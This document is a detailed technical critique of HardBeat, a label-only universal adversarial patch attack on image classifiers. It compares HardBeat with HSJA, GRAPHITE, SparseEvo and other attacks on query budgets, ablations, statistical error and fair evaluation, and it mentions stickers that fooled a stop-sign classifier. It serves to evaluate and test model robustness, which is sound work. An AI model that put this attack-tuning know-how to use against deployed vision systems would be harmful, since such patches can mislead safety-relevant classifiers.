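Research on whole images suggests what may lie between two good inputs. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, took pairs of images that a network assigned to the same class and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. They used GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and 5,000 pairs of each kind:

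| Pair | Median of the highest loss on the line | Probability of the shared class at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two real pictures | 1.79 | 17% |
| A real picture and an adversarial one | 5.99 | 0.25% |

Somewhere on the line between the two patches, therefore, the network typically stopped favouring the class it gave to both. This is evidence against the idea that blending alone produces better patches.

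The same experiments support a weaker claim, that a blend is a good starting point. Vrabel and colleagues took the worst point on the line between two real pictures and used gradients to improve it, moving only at right angles to the line. The loss fell close to zero after changes so small that the picture looked almost the same. The loss was then low along nearly all of the straight lines from the corrected point to the two original pictures. For pairs with an adversarial picture, they had to repeat the correction on each half of the path.

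HardBeat can't correct a blend as thoroughly. Vrabel and colleagues used 1,024 steps with exact gradients, whereas HardBeat makes one update in an estimated direction and then measures the result. If the patch doesn't enter the shortlist, the search moves on, so a blend that needs five steps to become excellent will rarely get them. However, patches from one attack are probably much more alike than two photographs, so the loss between them may rise far less. The patches also have to work on a hundred images at once, which Vrabel and colleagues did not study.

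### What happens without returns or blends

Tao and colleagues removed each component in turn and attacked the 90 CIFAR-10 class pairs again. The table gives the number of pairs above each ASR threshold.

| Version | Above 90% | Above 80% | Above 50% | Above 40% | Above 30% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardBeat as published | 7 | 11 | 25 | 33 | 40 | 60 |
| Without history | 7 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 31 | 52 |
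| Without interpolation | 3 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 35 |

Interpolation clearly matters to the published attack. Removing it cuts the number of pairs above 30% from 40 to 18, a far larger difference than the six or so pairs by which nearly identical versions of HardBeat can differ. The drop from 7 to 3 above 90% is weaker evidence, because a difference of four pairs could be due to chance. The loss ranges from 27% of the pairs above 80% to 57% of those above 90%, although Tao and colleagues describe it as about half in all ranges.

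The case for returning to earlier patches is less certain. Without it, the number of pairs above 90% doesn't change, and the number above 80% falls by only one. The number above 40% falls from 33 to 25, and the number above 30% from 40 to 31. These gaps are larger than most of the random variation in the other tests, but not by much. They also aren't independent, since a single pair that drops from 45% to 5% lowers the count in three columns of the table. If the effect is real, returning to earlier patches mainly helps on difficult pairs, where it turns a nearly useless patch into a partly effective one.

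The meaning of "without history" is also unclear, since blending needs stored patches too. It most likely means that HardBeat still blends but no longer returns to an earlier patch unchanged. Removing interpolation probably means skipping only step 5. HardBeat would then return to unblended patches much more often. In the earlier example with ASRs of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, it would restart from one of the three older patches in 57% of rounds instead of 22%.

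The low counts without interpolation could therefore have two causes. Blending may be valuable in itself, or restarting so often from the same few patches may be harmful and blending may only prevent that. Trying a version that always continues from its latest patch, without returning or blending, but keeps the importance weights would help separate the two causes, but Tao and colleagues don't report one. If that version did better than the one without interpolation, returning to earlier patches would hurt HardBeat's results unless it also blended them.

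Averaging two good patches would help even if the surface had only one optimum, so the results also don't show that it has two with a better one between them. Each update contains a lot of random error, so two good patches may lie on different sides of the best one. If both are equally far from it and their errors are independent, the patch halfway between them is typically only 71% as far away. A third possibility is that any sizeable change to a good patch would help by making the search less repetitive.

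Two experiments could distinguish these explanations. The first replaces each blend with the drawn patch plus random noise as large as the change blending would have made. If this works as well as blending, the position between two good patches has no special value. The second takes pairs of patches from the shortlist and measures the ASR at eleven evenly spaced points on the line between them, which takes 1,100 queries per pair. A peak in the middle would support the claim in the slides, while a dip would match what Vrabel and colleagues found for whole images. A peak could also appear because both patches lie near the same optimum and blending averages out their errors, so the tester should check that the ASR is lower on both sides of each patch before calling the two patches local optima. An owner who can see the model's scores can also plot those to find changes that don't show up in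 the labels.

### How long the shortlist should be

Tao and colleagues also tried shortlists of three and five patches:

| Patches on the shortlist | Above 90% | Above 80% | Above 50% | Above 40% | Above 30% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 22 | 25 | 34 | 60 |
| 4 (default) | 7 | 11 | 25 | 33 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 25 | 29 | 41 | 58 |

They explain the default as a compromise: a longer shortlist gives the attack more patches to choose from but makes it less likely to draw the best one. However, the shortest list produced the fewest pairs with an ASR above 90%, when by this reasoning it should have produced the most, since it draws the best patch most often. The differences are small enough to be chance, except perhaps for the eight pairs above 40%.

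Testing more extreme shortlist sizes would be more informative. With a shortlist of one, HardBeat would always start from its best patch or from a blend that includes it. With a shortlist of twenty, it could continue from patches that are clearly worse than the best, much as a random walk does. If even these sizes made little difference, a tester could keep the default and use the queries for something else.

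### An earlier attack with a memory

Tao and colleagues present HardBeat's use of earlier high-ASR patches, and its interpolation between them, as new, in contrast to existing attacks that do neither. But their list of existing attacks includes SparseEvo, whose genetic search also has a memory. It also includes Bandits, a score-based attack that uses gradient information from earlier rounds, as their appendix explains.

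They don't cite the closest precedent for memory in a label-only attack. Two years earlier, Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, presented a label-only attack built around its past queries. Aha! extends the Boundary Attack, so it works on one image at a time, but it gives the random noise a preferred direction μ, which it adjusts after every query:

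- If the noisy picture keeps the target label, μ becomes 0.99 · μ + 0.01 · noise.
- If it loses the target label, μ becomes 0.99 · μ − 0.01 · noise.

The attack thus leans towards noises that worked and away from those that failed. The influence of each query halves after about 69 more queries, so the attack relies less and less on results from places it has left. Li and colleagues justify reusing earlier results by arguing that the boundary is nearly flat close to a picture, so a direction that worked recently will probably work again.

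Aha! was not the first either. Li and colleagues describe one earlier label-only attack that learned from successful queries and another that learned from failures. On ResNet50, with 20,000 queries per picture, they compared the use of each kind of query by the average distance that remained between the altered picture and the original:

| Queries that Aha! remembers | Average distance |
|---|---|
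| Successes only | 7.465 |
| Failures only | 6.950 |
| Both | 6.203 |

Failed queries were more useful than successful ones, probably because fewer than 30% of queries succeeded. Li and colleagues did not publish a version without memory, so the total benefit of history is uncertain. HSJA, which has no memory, ended at a distance of 12.009, but much of the gap between it and Aha! comes from another technique. Aha! draws its noise at a quarter of the picture's width and height and then enlarges it. Without this step, its distance was 10.823, only 10% below HSJA's.

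Aha! keeps one running average of directions and never goes back to an earlier picture, while HardBeat stores whole patches and can return to them or blend them. Using history in a label-only attack was therefore not new in 2023, but returning to strong patches and blending them in a universal patch attack may well have been.

HardBeat could combine the two kinds of memory by keeping a separate μ for each attack image and shifting its noises accordingly, without extra queries. The shift could make the noises more likely to produce the target label, and so give HardBeat mixed labels on images where it would otherwise get only failures. Whenever an image's labels are mixed, the shift itself would cancel out of the direction formula, because the weights on the noises add up to zero. After a jump to a distant patch, the old μ might point the wrong way, so the program should probably store μ with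 each patch and restore it on return. Aha! can't help with images on which no noise has ever worked, because its memory would then contain only directions to avoid.

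## Spending the query budget

After initialisation, each round of HardBeat uses queries for two things, estimating a direction and measuring the new patch. With n attack images and b noises per image, the estimate takes n × b queries and the measurement takes another n, so the cost of a round is

n · b + n = n · (b + 1) queries.

Tao and colleagues state n, which is usually 100, but not b. If b is 10, for example, each round uses 1,100 queries and a budget of 50,000 allows 45 rounds. Initialisation draws on the same budget, so if it uses 10,000 queries, 36 rounds remain.

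The real b may have been smaller. Tao and colleagues show pictures from iterations 6 and 7 of an online test with ten attack images and 240 queries. If these iterations were rounds of the main loop, b was at most 2 in that test.

### Images, noises and rounds

With a fixed query budget, an attacker who uses more images, more noises per image or more rounds must reduce at least one of the other two. The last column of the table gives the result of Xu and colleagues' formula for the ideal case, for a patch of 147 numbers.

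| Images (n) | Noises per image (b) | Queries per round | Rounds in 50,000 queries | Typical error of one image's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,100 | 45 | 78° |
| 100 | 50 | 5,100 | 9 | 62° |
| 50 | 10 | 550 | 90 | 78° |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 454 | 78° |
| 10 | 109 | 1,100 | 45 | 46° |

The first and last rows use the same number of queries. Different images need different changes to the patch, so a hundred rough directions represent the class better than ten precise ones. This favours many images with few noises each. If every image needed the same change, the two settings would work about equally well, since both average roughly 1,000 labels.

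Each image needs enough noises, because with only a few the model often returns the same label every time, which gives no information about direction. Suppose 5% of noises work on a certain frog image. The chance that every noise fails is about 60% with ten noises and less than 1% with 109.

The number of rounds also limits how far the patch can change. Adam changes each colour value by at most roughly the learning rate per round, so moving a colour from 0 to 1 in 45 rounds takes a learning rate of at least about 0.02. With the common default of 0.001, a colour would move by less than 5% of its range over the whole attack. Tao and colleagues don't give their rate. A tester who changes n or b should adjust the learning rate too, or the comparison will partly measure how far each version could move.

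Skipping the measurement of the new patch would save only 9% of a round's queries when b is 10, and HardBeat needs that measurement to rank its stored patches. Estimating each direction from a random quarter of the images would save much more. With 25 images for the direction and all 100 for the measurement, a round would use 350 queries and the budget would cover 142 rounds. Croce and colleagues' universal attack similarly works on 30 images at a time. However, HardBeat's importance weights compare each image's decision values with those from the previous round, and an image left out for several rounds would have only an old value for comparison.

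### The error in a measured ASR

A model normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so the ASR on 100 attack images is exact for those images. The uncertainty comes from using it as an estimate for all frogs. For a share p measured on n randomly chosen images, the usual standard error is

√(p · (1 − p) / n).

Near an ASR of 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 images, 7 with 50, 9 with 30 and 16 with 10. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so a measured ASR of 50% on ten images is compatible with a true ASR anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

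Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against relying on this formula for small samples. In their simulations with 100 test items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely at the extremes. If a patch flips all ten images, the formula gives an error of zero, as if success were certain. The Wilson interval, one of the two alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 72% to 100% in this case.

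When an attacker tests two patches on the same images, the difference between their success rates can be estimated more precisely than either rate, because only the images on which the patches disagree affect the difference. Suppose one patch flips the labels of 53 out of 100 images, another flips 50, and they disagree on 13. The standard error of the difference is then about 3.6 points, compared with 7.1 if the attacker had tested each patch on a separate set of 100 images. Even so, a lead of three images is too small to show which patch is better.

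### Why the best patch looks better than it is

HardBeat measures dozens of patches and keeps returning to those with the highest ASR. Some of these score high partly by luck in the images used to test them. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, calculate how much the best of several noisy scores overstates the true value. If all candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by an average of about 1.5 standard errors with 10 candidates and 2.2 with 50. If 50 patches each had a true ASR of 50% and were each measured on a separate set of 100 images, the best would appear to have an ASR of about 61%.

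HardBeat's bias from this source should be smaller, because all its patches are tested on the same images and many of the patches look alike. Viakhirev and colleagues tested eight configurations of one language model with 64 exam questions. The best score was too high by 3.1 points when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered eight questions of its own. Their budget counts questions, not answers, so sharing also gave each configuration eight times as many questions. A patch attacker's budget counts every answer, so the attacker would gain less from sharing.

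The bias probably does the most harm during initialisation. If 50 random patches would each flip 2% of all frogs, and their results are independent, the best of them will typically flip five or six of the 100 attack images. HardBeat then fixes that patch's position for the rest of the attack, although the patch is no better than the other 49. Testing a few new patterns at each of the three best positions, using 100 queries per pattern, would guard against this.

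Later rounds add a different bias because HardBeat uses the same images to decide how to change the patch. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a similar loop in which language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a version if it scored better on a small set of tasks. The final score on the small set exceeded the accuracy on 600 unused tasks by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The second stage of HardBeat's initialisation follows the same keep-if-better rule, but these figures don't transfer directly because patches may overfit more or less than instructions do.

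The remedy is to pick the final patch by its ASR on the attack images, then measure it once on held-out images that played no part in the attack. Measuring it on 100 held-out images uses only 0.2% of a 50,000-query budget, but the standard error near 50% is still 5 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes 625 images. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused tasks removed the bias on average, but left individual estimates off by about 6 points.

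The bias would return if researchers tested four finished patches on the held-out images and published the best result, or ran the whole attack many times and reported only the best run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. In a simulation, testing 20 versions privately and publishing the best raised the expected top score by about 50 points on the site's scale.

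Tao and colleagues measure their final ASRs on the whole test set. They limited GTSRB to 50 attack images because some classes have too few test images, which suggests that the attack images also came from the test set. This overlap would barely affect the ASR on CIFAR-10, but it could raise the ASR in small GTSRB classes. Suppose a patch flips 90% of the attack images and 80% of the other test images in a class. In a CIFAR-10 class with 100 attack images among 1,000 test images, the combined ASR would be 81%. In a GTSRB class with 50 attack images among 60 test images, it would be 88%.

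### How quickly HardBeat improves

Tao and colleagues plotted ASR against the number of queries for CIFAR-10 pairs on ResNet18. About half of the plotted pairs passed 70% within 10,000 queries. The frog-to-dog pair was slower. It reached 60% after 25,000 queries and 95% after 50,000, so a tester who stopped halfway would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

If b was 10, the first 10,000 queries allowed at most nine rounds, even if initialisation used none of them. Either b was smaller, or easy pairs need very few updates.

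The curves make HardBeat look faster than it usually is, because Tao and colleagues plotted only the 11 pairs on which it ended with an ASR above 80%. They argue that pairs with a low ASR are uninformative, but a tester doesn't know beforehand whether a pair's ASR will be high or low. Of all 90 pairs, 46 ended above 20% and 40 above 30%, so the median pair finished between 20% and 30% after 50,000 queries.

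Choosing pairs by HardBeat's final ASR also biases the comparison with HSJA. HSJA passed 50% ASR within 10,000 queries on three of the plotted pairs (deer-to-bird, dog-to-cat and frog-to-bird) but did poorly on others even with 50,000. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because HSJA succeeds where the loss surface is flat around a minimum and misses narrow minima, but they didn't measure the surface. Plotting each attack's median over all 90 pairs would be a fairer comparison.

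### More attack images help HardBeat but not HSJA

The next table gives the number of CIFAR-10 pairs above each ASR threshold for different numbers of attack images. The budget is 50,000 queries throughout, so more images mean fewer rounds.

| Attack images | Rounds if b = 10 | Attack | Above 90% | Above 80% | Above 50% | Above 30% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 454 | HSJA | 1 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 19 |
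| 10 | 454 | HardBeat | 2 | 4 | 12 | 19 | 35 |
| 30 | 151 | HSJA | 2 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 19 |
| 30 | 151 | HardBeat | 4 | 7 | 19 | 29 | 54 |
| 50 | 90 | HSJA | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 50 | 90 | HardBeat | 3 | 8 | 22 | 33 | 56 |
| 100 | 45 | HSJA | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| 100 | 45 | HardBeat | 7 | 11 | 25 | 40 | 60 |

HardBeat improves with nearly every increase in the number of images. At the 10%, 30% and 50% thresholds, going from 10 to 30 images adds the most pairs. With 30 images, it passes the 30% threshold on 29 pairs, nearly three quarters of the number it reaches with 100. For most of the 11 pairs in the query plot, 20 images were enough for an ASR above 70%, while two harder pairs needed 70 to 80. It is unknown whether 200 images would help further, since they would halve the number of rounds again.

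HSJA does best with 30 images, and with 100 it no longer has any pairs above 80%. Tao and colleagues attribute the decline to the more varied features in a larger image set, which HSJA can't balance when it averages directions. That is plausible, but a shortage of rounds is a simpler explanation and could account for much of the decline, because a round with ten times as many images uses ten times as many queries.

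SparseEvo's results support the simpler explanation. It uses genetic search and has no averaged directions that could cancel, yet the number of pairs on which it passed 10% fell from 33 with ten images to 14 with a hundred. Measuring each new candidate on more images also leaves it fewer generations within the query budget.

HardBeat loses as many rounds as HSJA and still improves, so its weighting probably makes better use of the extra images. A tester could separate the two effects by running HSJA with 100 images and 500,000 queries, which would restore the number of rounds it had with ten images. If HSJA then improved on its ten-image result, the budget was limiting it; otherwise, Tao and colleagues' explanation would look stronger.

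### Patch size and shape

A larger patch costs no more per query. Tao and colleagues kept the budget at 50,000 and tried several sizes and shapes on CIFAR-10:

| Patch | Pixels | HardBeat above 90% | Above 80% | Above 50% | Above 30% | Above 10% | HSJA above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 23 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 21 | 36 | 3 |
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 7 | 11 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 7 |
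| 3 × 16 | 48 | 3 | 7 | 25 | 36 | 53 | 6 |
| 5 × 10 | 50 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 55 | 6 |
| Two of 5 × 5 | 50 | 3 | 9 | 24 | 35 | 47 | 6 |

Larger patches clearly work better, even though small ones are easier to search. By the formula used earlier, ten noises give a typical error in the estimated direction of 60° for the 27 numbers of a 3 by 3 patch, against 78° for the 147 numbers of a 7 by 7 patch. The larger patch's extra influence evidently outweighs this loss of accuracy.

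Shape matters much less. The gaps between shapes above 50% are no bigger than those between nearly identical versions of HardBeat. The two separate squares may be an exception, since they passed 10% on 13 fewer pairs than the single square did. The first stage of initialisation had to find two good positions at once, which may be why more pairs failed to get started. The two squares still passed 60% on more pairs than the single square, 23 compared with 19.

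An attacker who can accept a more visible patch can therefore save queries. MohajerAnsari and colleagues make this trade-off explicit in PatchBandit, an attack on object detectors, which find and label the separate objects in a picture. PatchBandit uses the detector's scores and makes a new patch for each picture. It starts with a small patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls. The attack succeeds when confidence in the picture's original top class falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less, so it hides an object without having to produce a chosen label.

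| Detector | Patch | Success | Median area | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Grows when needed | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 |
| YOLOv5 | Fixed at 160 pixels wide | 71.1% | 14.8% | 133 |
| Faster R-CNN | Grows when needed | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 |
| Faster R-CNN | Fixed at 160 pixels wide | 79.6% | 14.8% | 111 |

On YOLOv5, the large fixed patch used about an eighth of the queries but covered nearly twice the area and succeeded less often. On Faster R-CNN, it saved few queries and covered 16 times the area. Making PatchBandit enlarge the patch sooner cut the queries on YOLOv5 from 1,079 to 529, with the same median area and success rate. The attack had evidently been using queries on patches that were too small to work.

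For the growing patch on YOLOv5, the paper gives a median of 1,079 queries in one table but 49 in another and in its text. In all four pairs of conflicting figures for YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, the larger number is 22 times the smaller, plus one. The smaller numbers are therefore probably iterations, with 22 queries in each and one more for the clean picture. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the 49 to say that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier attack with 110,000. With 1,079, the ratio is about 100. The earlier attack also had a different task, which was to make a universal patch.

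MohajerAnsari and colleagues multiply median queries by median area to get a convenient single score. Halving the area improves this score as much as halving the queries, but the relative value of the two depends on the attacker and the target. The score also favours the fixed patch on YOLOv5 despite its lower success rate. Separate results for several patch sizes and query budgets are more useful.

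HardBeat could also start with a small patch and enlarge it during the search. However, a stall would be harder to recognise than with scores because ASR changes in steps. The program would also have to enlarge the stored patches before blending them.

### When direction estimates are worth their price

Estimating a direction takes many queries before the patch changes. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, argue that this is wasteful early on, when the attack is still far from its goal and almost any sensible change would help. Their attack, TEA, uses only labels, but it alters whole images one at a time and doesn't make universal patches.

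TEA starts from a picture of the target class and makes it look more and more like the picture under attack, while keeping the target label:

1. It finds the edges in the target picture, because classifiers rely heavily on them, and mostly leaves them alone.
2. It blends the smooth areas towards the other picture, with one query per move, and lengthens the move by 10% after each success. The first failure ends this stage.
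3. It does the same in small squares where the two pictures still differ most, until 25 attempts in a row have failed.
4. It hands over to an attack that estimates directions.

Every query in the first three stages tests a picture that the attack can keep. On average over four networks, TEA needed 251 queries to remove 60% of the distance between the two pictures, while the next fastest attack, Aha!, needed 845. After 500 queries on ResNet50, the median distance was 46.8 for TEA and 87.7 for HSJA.

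TEA's early lead over the best competitors doesn't last. After 5,000 queries on ResNet50, the median distance was 18.3 for TEA with its follow-up attack and 18.4 for Aha!. Aha! was slightly ahead after 10,000 queries. A fast start therefore matters most when the budget is a few hundred or a few thousand queries.

When to begin estimating directions matters for HardBeat as well as TEA, even though TEA's moves shorten a distance, which a patch attack doesn't have. HardBeat's second initialisation stage uses 100 queries to test each random change, so a 1,100-query round of direction estimation uses as many queries as 11 such tests. If random changes still succeed more often than once in 11 tries, and each success gains about as much as a full round would, it is too early to switch. HardBeat switches after a fixed number of repetitions. Switching after a run of failures, as TEA does, would adapt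 the timing to each class pair, though a run of 25 failures would take 2,500 queries.

### Equal query counts can hide unequal costs

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, compared patch attacks by running time as well as queries. STROKE sees the model's scores and attacks one picture at a time. It adds small coloured rectangles that reduce the confidence in the original label, then replaces them one by one with better ones. Gupta and colleagues reran two other score-based attacks on the same ImageNet pictures and hardware: IMPACT, which evolves several irregular patches, and Patch-RS, the patch version of Croce and colleagues' Sparse-RS. These are the untargeted results on ResNet-50, with a limit of 10,000 queries per picture:

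| Attack | Success | Average queries | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE and IMPACT use almost the same number of queries, but IMPACT takes about 100 times as long. The difference may not matter on a paid service that limits how fast customers can send pictures, but it determines whether testing one's own model on thousands of pictures is practical. Tao and colleagues had the same problem with GRAPHITE, one of their baselines, which took about 12 minutes per class pair. Testing it on all 1,806 GTSRB pairs would have taken 15 days, so they used 200.

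The averages count each failure as 10,000 queries. IMPACT fails in 4.2% of attacks, and these failures account for 420 of its average of 839 queries. Over successful attacks only, the averages are about 440 for IMPACT and 650 for STROKE, which reverses their order. Both ways of counting are valid, but the first depends on the query limit the tester chose, and the second makes an attack look more efficient if it fails on hard pictures.

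When the baselines were rerun, IMPACT's success rate in this setting barely changed from the published 96.4%, but its average number of queries fell by a fifth from the published 1,044.

The area limits still differed in an important way. Patch-RS had to stay within its limit on each picture, while STROKE's 2% limit applies to the average over all pictures in a batch. That average includes pictures on which the attack had already succeeded with few rectangles, so under the published algorithm the rectangles can cover more than 2% of a difficult picture.

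Comparisons can be just as misleading when attackers have different information. In a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya and colleagues found papers in which the proposed attack had more information than the baselines. When they gave one such baseline the same extra models, the paper's claim that its attack was better no longer held.

### What a tester should record

Two attacks are comparable only if the tester keeps the following for both:

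- Access: whether the attack saw labels or scores, and whether it had other models or pictures of the target class.
- Goal: whether one patch had to work on a whole class or on a single picture, and whether any wrong label counted as a success.
- Queries: the total number of images sent, including those for initialisation, measurement and abandoned patches. Testing one patch on 100 images is 100 queries, even if the program sends them as one batch.
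- Settings: the numbers of attack images, noises and rounds, the length of initialisation, the size of the noise and the learning rate. HardBeat's program takes the class pair, patch size and query limit as options and, according to Tao and colleagues, uses a 7 by 7 patch and 50,000 queries by default, so the tester should save the exact command as well.
- Patch: its size, shape and position, and whether the size limit applied to every picture or only on average.
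- Progress: the ASR on held-out images after, say, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 queries, with the number of images and a Wilson interval. The attack must not use these measurements, and the tester should count their queries separately.
- Failures: the results for every class pair, including those that stayed near zero, and the rule for counting failures in any average.
- Repeats: the number of runs with different random seeds, and the result of each.
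- Time: the hardware and the seconds per finished patch, with time spent waiting for a remote service listed separately.

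## Judging the reported success rates

In their main evaluation, Tao and colleagues counted the class pairs above each ASR threshold for eight models, two on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN, GTSRB and STL-10 (13,000 labelled photographs in ten classes). They used a random 200 of GTSRB's 1,806 pairs, making a total of 940 pairs across the eight models.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without a patch | Pairs | HardBeat above 90% | HSJA above 90% | HardBeat above 50% | HSJA above 50% |
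|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 93.1% | 90 | 7 | 0 | 25 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 92.4% | 90 | 12 | 0 | 26 | 9 |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 95.0% | 90 | 4 | 0 | 34 | 9 |
| SVHN | ResNet34 | 95.4% | 90 | 3 | 0 | 33 | 12 |
| STL-10 | GoogLeNet | 71.0% | 90 | 12 | 4 | 35 | 12 |
| STL-10 | DenseNet121 | 69.6% | 90 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 |
| GTSRB | MobileNet v2 | 97.7% | 200 | 8 | 4 | 38 | 12 |
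| GTSRB | ResNet50 | 96.6% | 200 | 20 | 8 | 49 | 17 |

HardBeat passes 90% on 69 of the 940 pairs (7%), HSJA on 16 (2%), GRAPHITE on four and SparseEvo on two. HardBeat leads the three label-only baselines on every model and at every threshold. The paper reports no repeated runs, but the lead is unlikely to be luck because it appears on eight separately trained models. The size of the lead on any one model is less certain.

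Tao and colleagues summarise HardBeat's lead as more than twice as many patches with success rates above 90%, a ratio that comes from the traffic signs. On the other six models, HardBeat passes 90% on 41 pairs and HSJA on 4. On all 1,806 sign pairs, the counts are 156 against 74 for ResNet50 and 70 against 28 for MobileNet. The sample of 200 sign pairs was representative, since HardBeat passed the 90% mark on 10% of the sampled ResNet50 pairs and 8.6% of the full set. Tao and colleagues suspect that signs are easier for every attack because a model can recognise them by simple features.

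### What happens on a typical pair

A count of pairs above 90% describes only the best results. The paper gives no average ASR, but its counts at all nine thresholds limit what the average could be. A pair that passes 30% but not 40% has an ASR between the two, so placing every pair at the bottom of its band gives the lowest possible average, and placing every pair at the top gives the highest. Over the 940 pairs, HardBeat averages between 26% and 36%, and HSJA between 9% and 19%. HardBeat's median ASR is between 10% and 20%, and its ASR is 10% or less on 401 pairs (43%).

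Results at the lowest thresholds also need careful reading because the ASR includes pictures that the model already mislabels as the target class. The two STL-10 models are wrong on about 30% of clean test pictures. If such a model mistakes 12% of cats for dogs, a patch with no effect passes the 10% threshold for that pair. Clean errors can't explain success rates above 90%, but a tester should measure how often each source class gets the target label without a patch and report that rate with the ASR.

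### Two baselines with a different purpose

Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020), in *GRAPHITE*, set out to make stickers for real objects. Their label-only attack changes one picture, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and has four steps:

1. Cover the object with a picture of the target class.
2. Remove one small square of this cover at a time, and note how much the success rate falls.
3. Cut away the squares that matter least.
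4. Adjust the colours of what remains, using an estimated gradient.

The success rate in these steps is the share of simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions in which the model gives the target label. The attack averaged 77.8% across all 1,806 sign pairs, with 126,000 queries per pair. It changed 16.63% of the picture, more than three times the area of HardBeat's patch. The model also classified a stop sign with printed stickers as a 30 km/h speed limit sign in 201 of 210 outdoor photographs.

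*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) presents SparseEvo, an attack that tries to change as few pixels of a single picture as possible. It also needs a picture of the target class. Each candidate is a string of bits, one per pixel, where 1 copies the pixel from the target picture and 0 leaves it unchanged. Genetic search then looks for a string with few ones that still produces the target label. In one example, changing 78 of 50,176 pixels was enough to get a traffic light labeled as a street sign. *RLGPA* (2026), a paper on a newer attack of this kind, describes SparseEvo's results on this task as strong.

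Neither method suits a universal patch. SparseEvo can only use pixels copied from one target-class picture, and those pixels have to work on a hundred different source pictures. It also doesn't make a patch in the usual sense, because the search has no rule that keeps the chosen pixels together. According to *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023), the string of bits can't define a connected region, although the chosen pixels could form a block by chance.

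Tao and colleagues adapted both attacks by giving them a set of source pictures instead of one. They regard this as a natural extension, which it is for GRAPHITE, because GRAPHITE already averages labels over many versions of a picture. They also gave both attacks a target-class picture, which HardBeat doesn't get, and let GRAPHITE use 120,000 to 160,000 queries per pair except on traffic signs. Both baselines therefore had more information than HardBeat, the reverse of the unfair comparisons that Suya and colleagues found.

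### Patches cut down after they were finished

The 49-pixel limit put GRAPHITE and SparseEvo at a disadvantage. Both produced far larger patches, which Tao and colleagues cut down to 49 pixels afterwards for the main comparison. They also published results for the full-size patches, and the table gives totals for both sets of results over the 940 pairs.

| Attack | Average pixels changed, by model | Above 90% | Above 80% | Above 50% | Above 30% | Above 10% |
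|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardBeat | 49 | 69 | 117 | 261 | 378 | 539 |
| HSJA | 49 | 16 | 23 | 84 | 126 | 234 |
| GRAPHITE, cut down | 49 | 4 | 8 | 22 | 65 | 195 |
| GRAPHITE, full size | 92 to 265 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 140 | 347 |
| SparseEvo, cut down | 49 | 2 | 6 | 32 | 86 | 281 |
| SparseEvo, full size | 60 to 362 | 10 | 27 | 72 | 185 | 422 |

Cutting pixels from the patches eliminated more than half of the success rates above 50%. This loss isn't surprising, since the pixels in both attacks were chosen to work together. The paper doesn't specify which pixels were removed.

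Tao and colleagues could have shrunk GRAPHITE's patches more fairly by using Feng and colleagues' optional limit on the number of changed pixels. This limit applies before the attack adjusts the colours, so the final step would have fitted the colours to the small patch. Tao and colleagues don't mention trying it. With a limit as tight as 49 pixels, GRAPHITE might have found no starting point that worked, but the experiment would have shown whether the attack or the trimming was at fault.

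Even so, trimming doesn't explain HardBeat's lead. With full-size patches, which are up to seven times as large, the two baselines together exceed a 50% success rate on fewer pairs than HardBeat alone. SparseEvo's full-size patches exceed 10% on slightly more pairs than HardBeat's on both SVHN models and one traffic sign model, but they seldom go much higher. This fits an attack that can select pixels but can't improve their colours.

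### HSJA and the attacks that lost their scores

HSJA is the strongest label-only baseline, with a success rate above 50%, and its adaptation was simpler. Tao and colleagues confined its changes to a 7 by 7 square, removed the limit on their strength, and estimated directions from many pictures instead of one. Vo and colleagues found that HSJA and similar attacks do badly when they may change only a few pixels. Their finding counts less against HSJA as a baseline here because the square is given, while in their task the attack must also choose which pixels to change.

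The settings are a bigger problem. The main comparison uses 100 attack images, which suits HardBeat better than HSJA. It is also unclear whether HSJA started from the position and colours that HardBeat's initialisation finds. If it didn't, part of the gap in success rates comes from the starting patch rather than the search.

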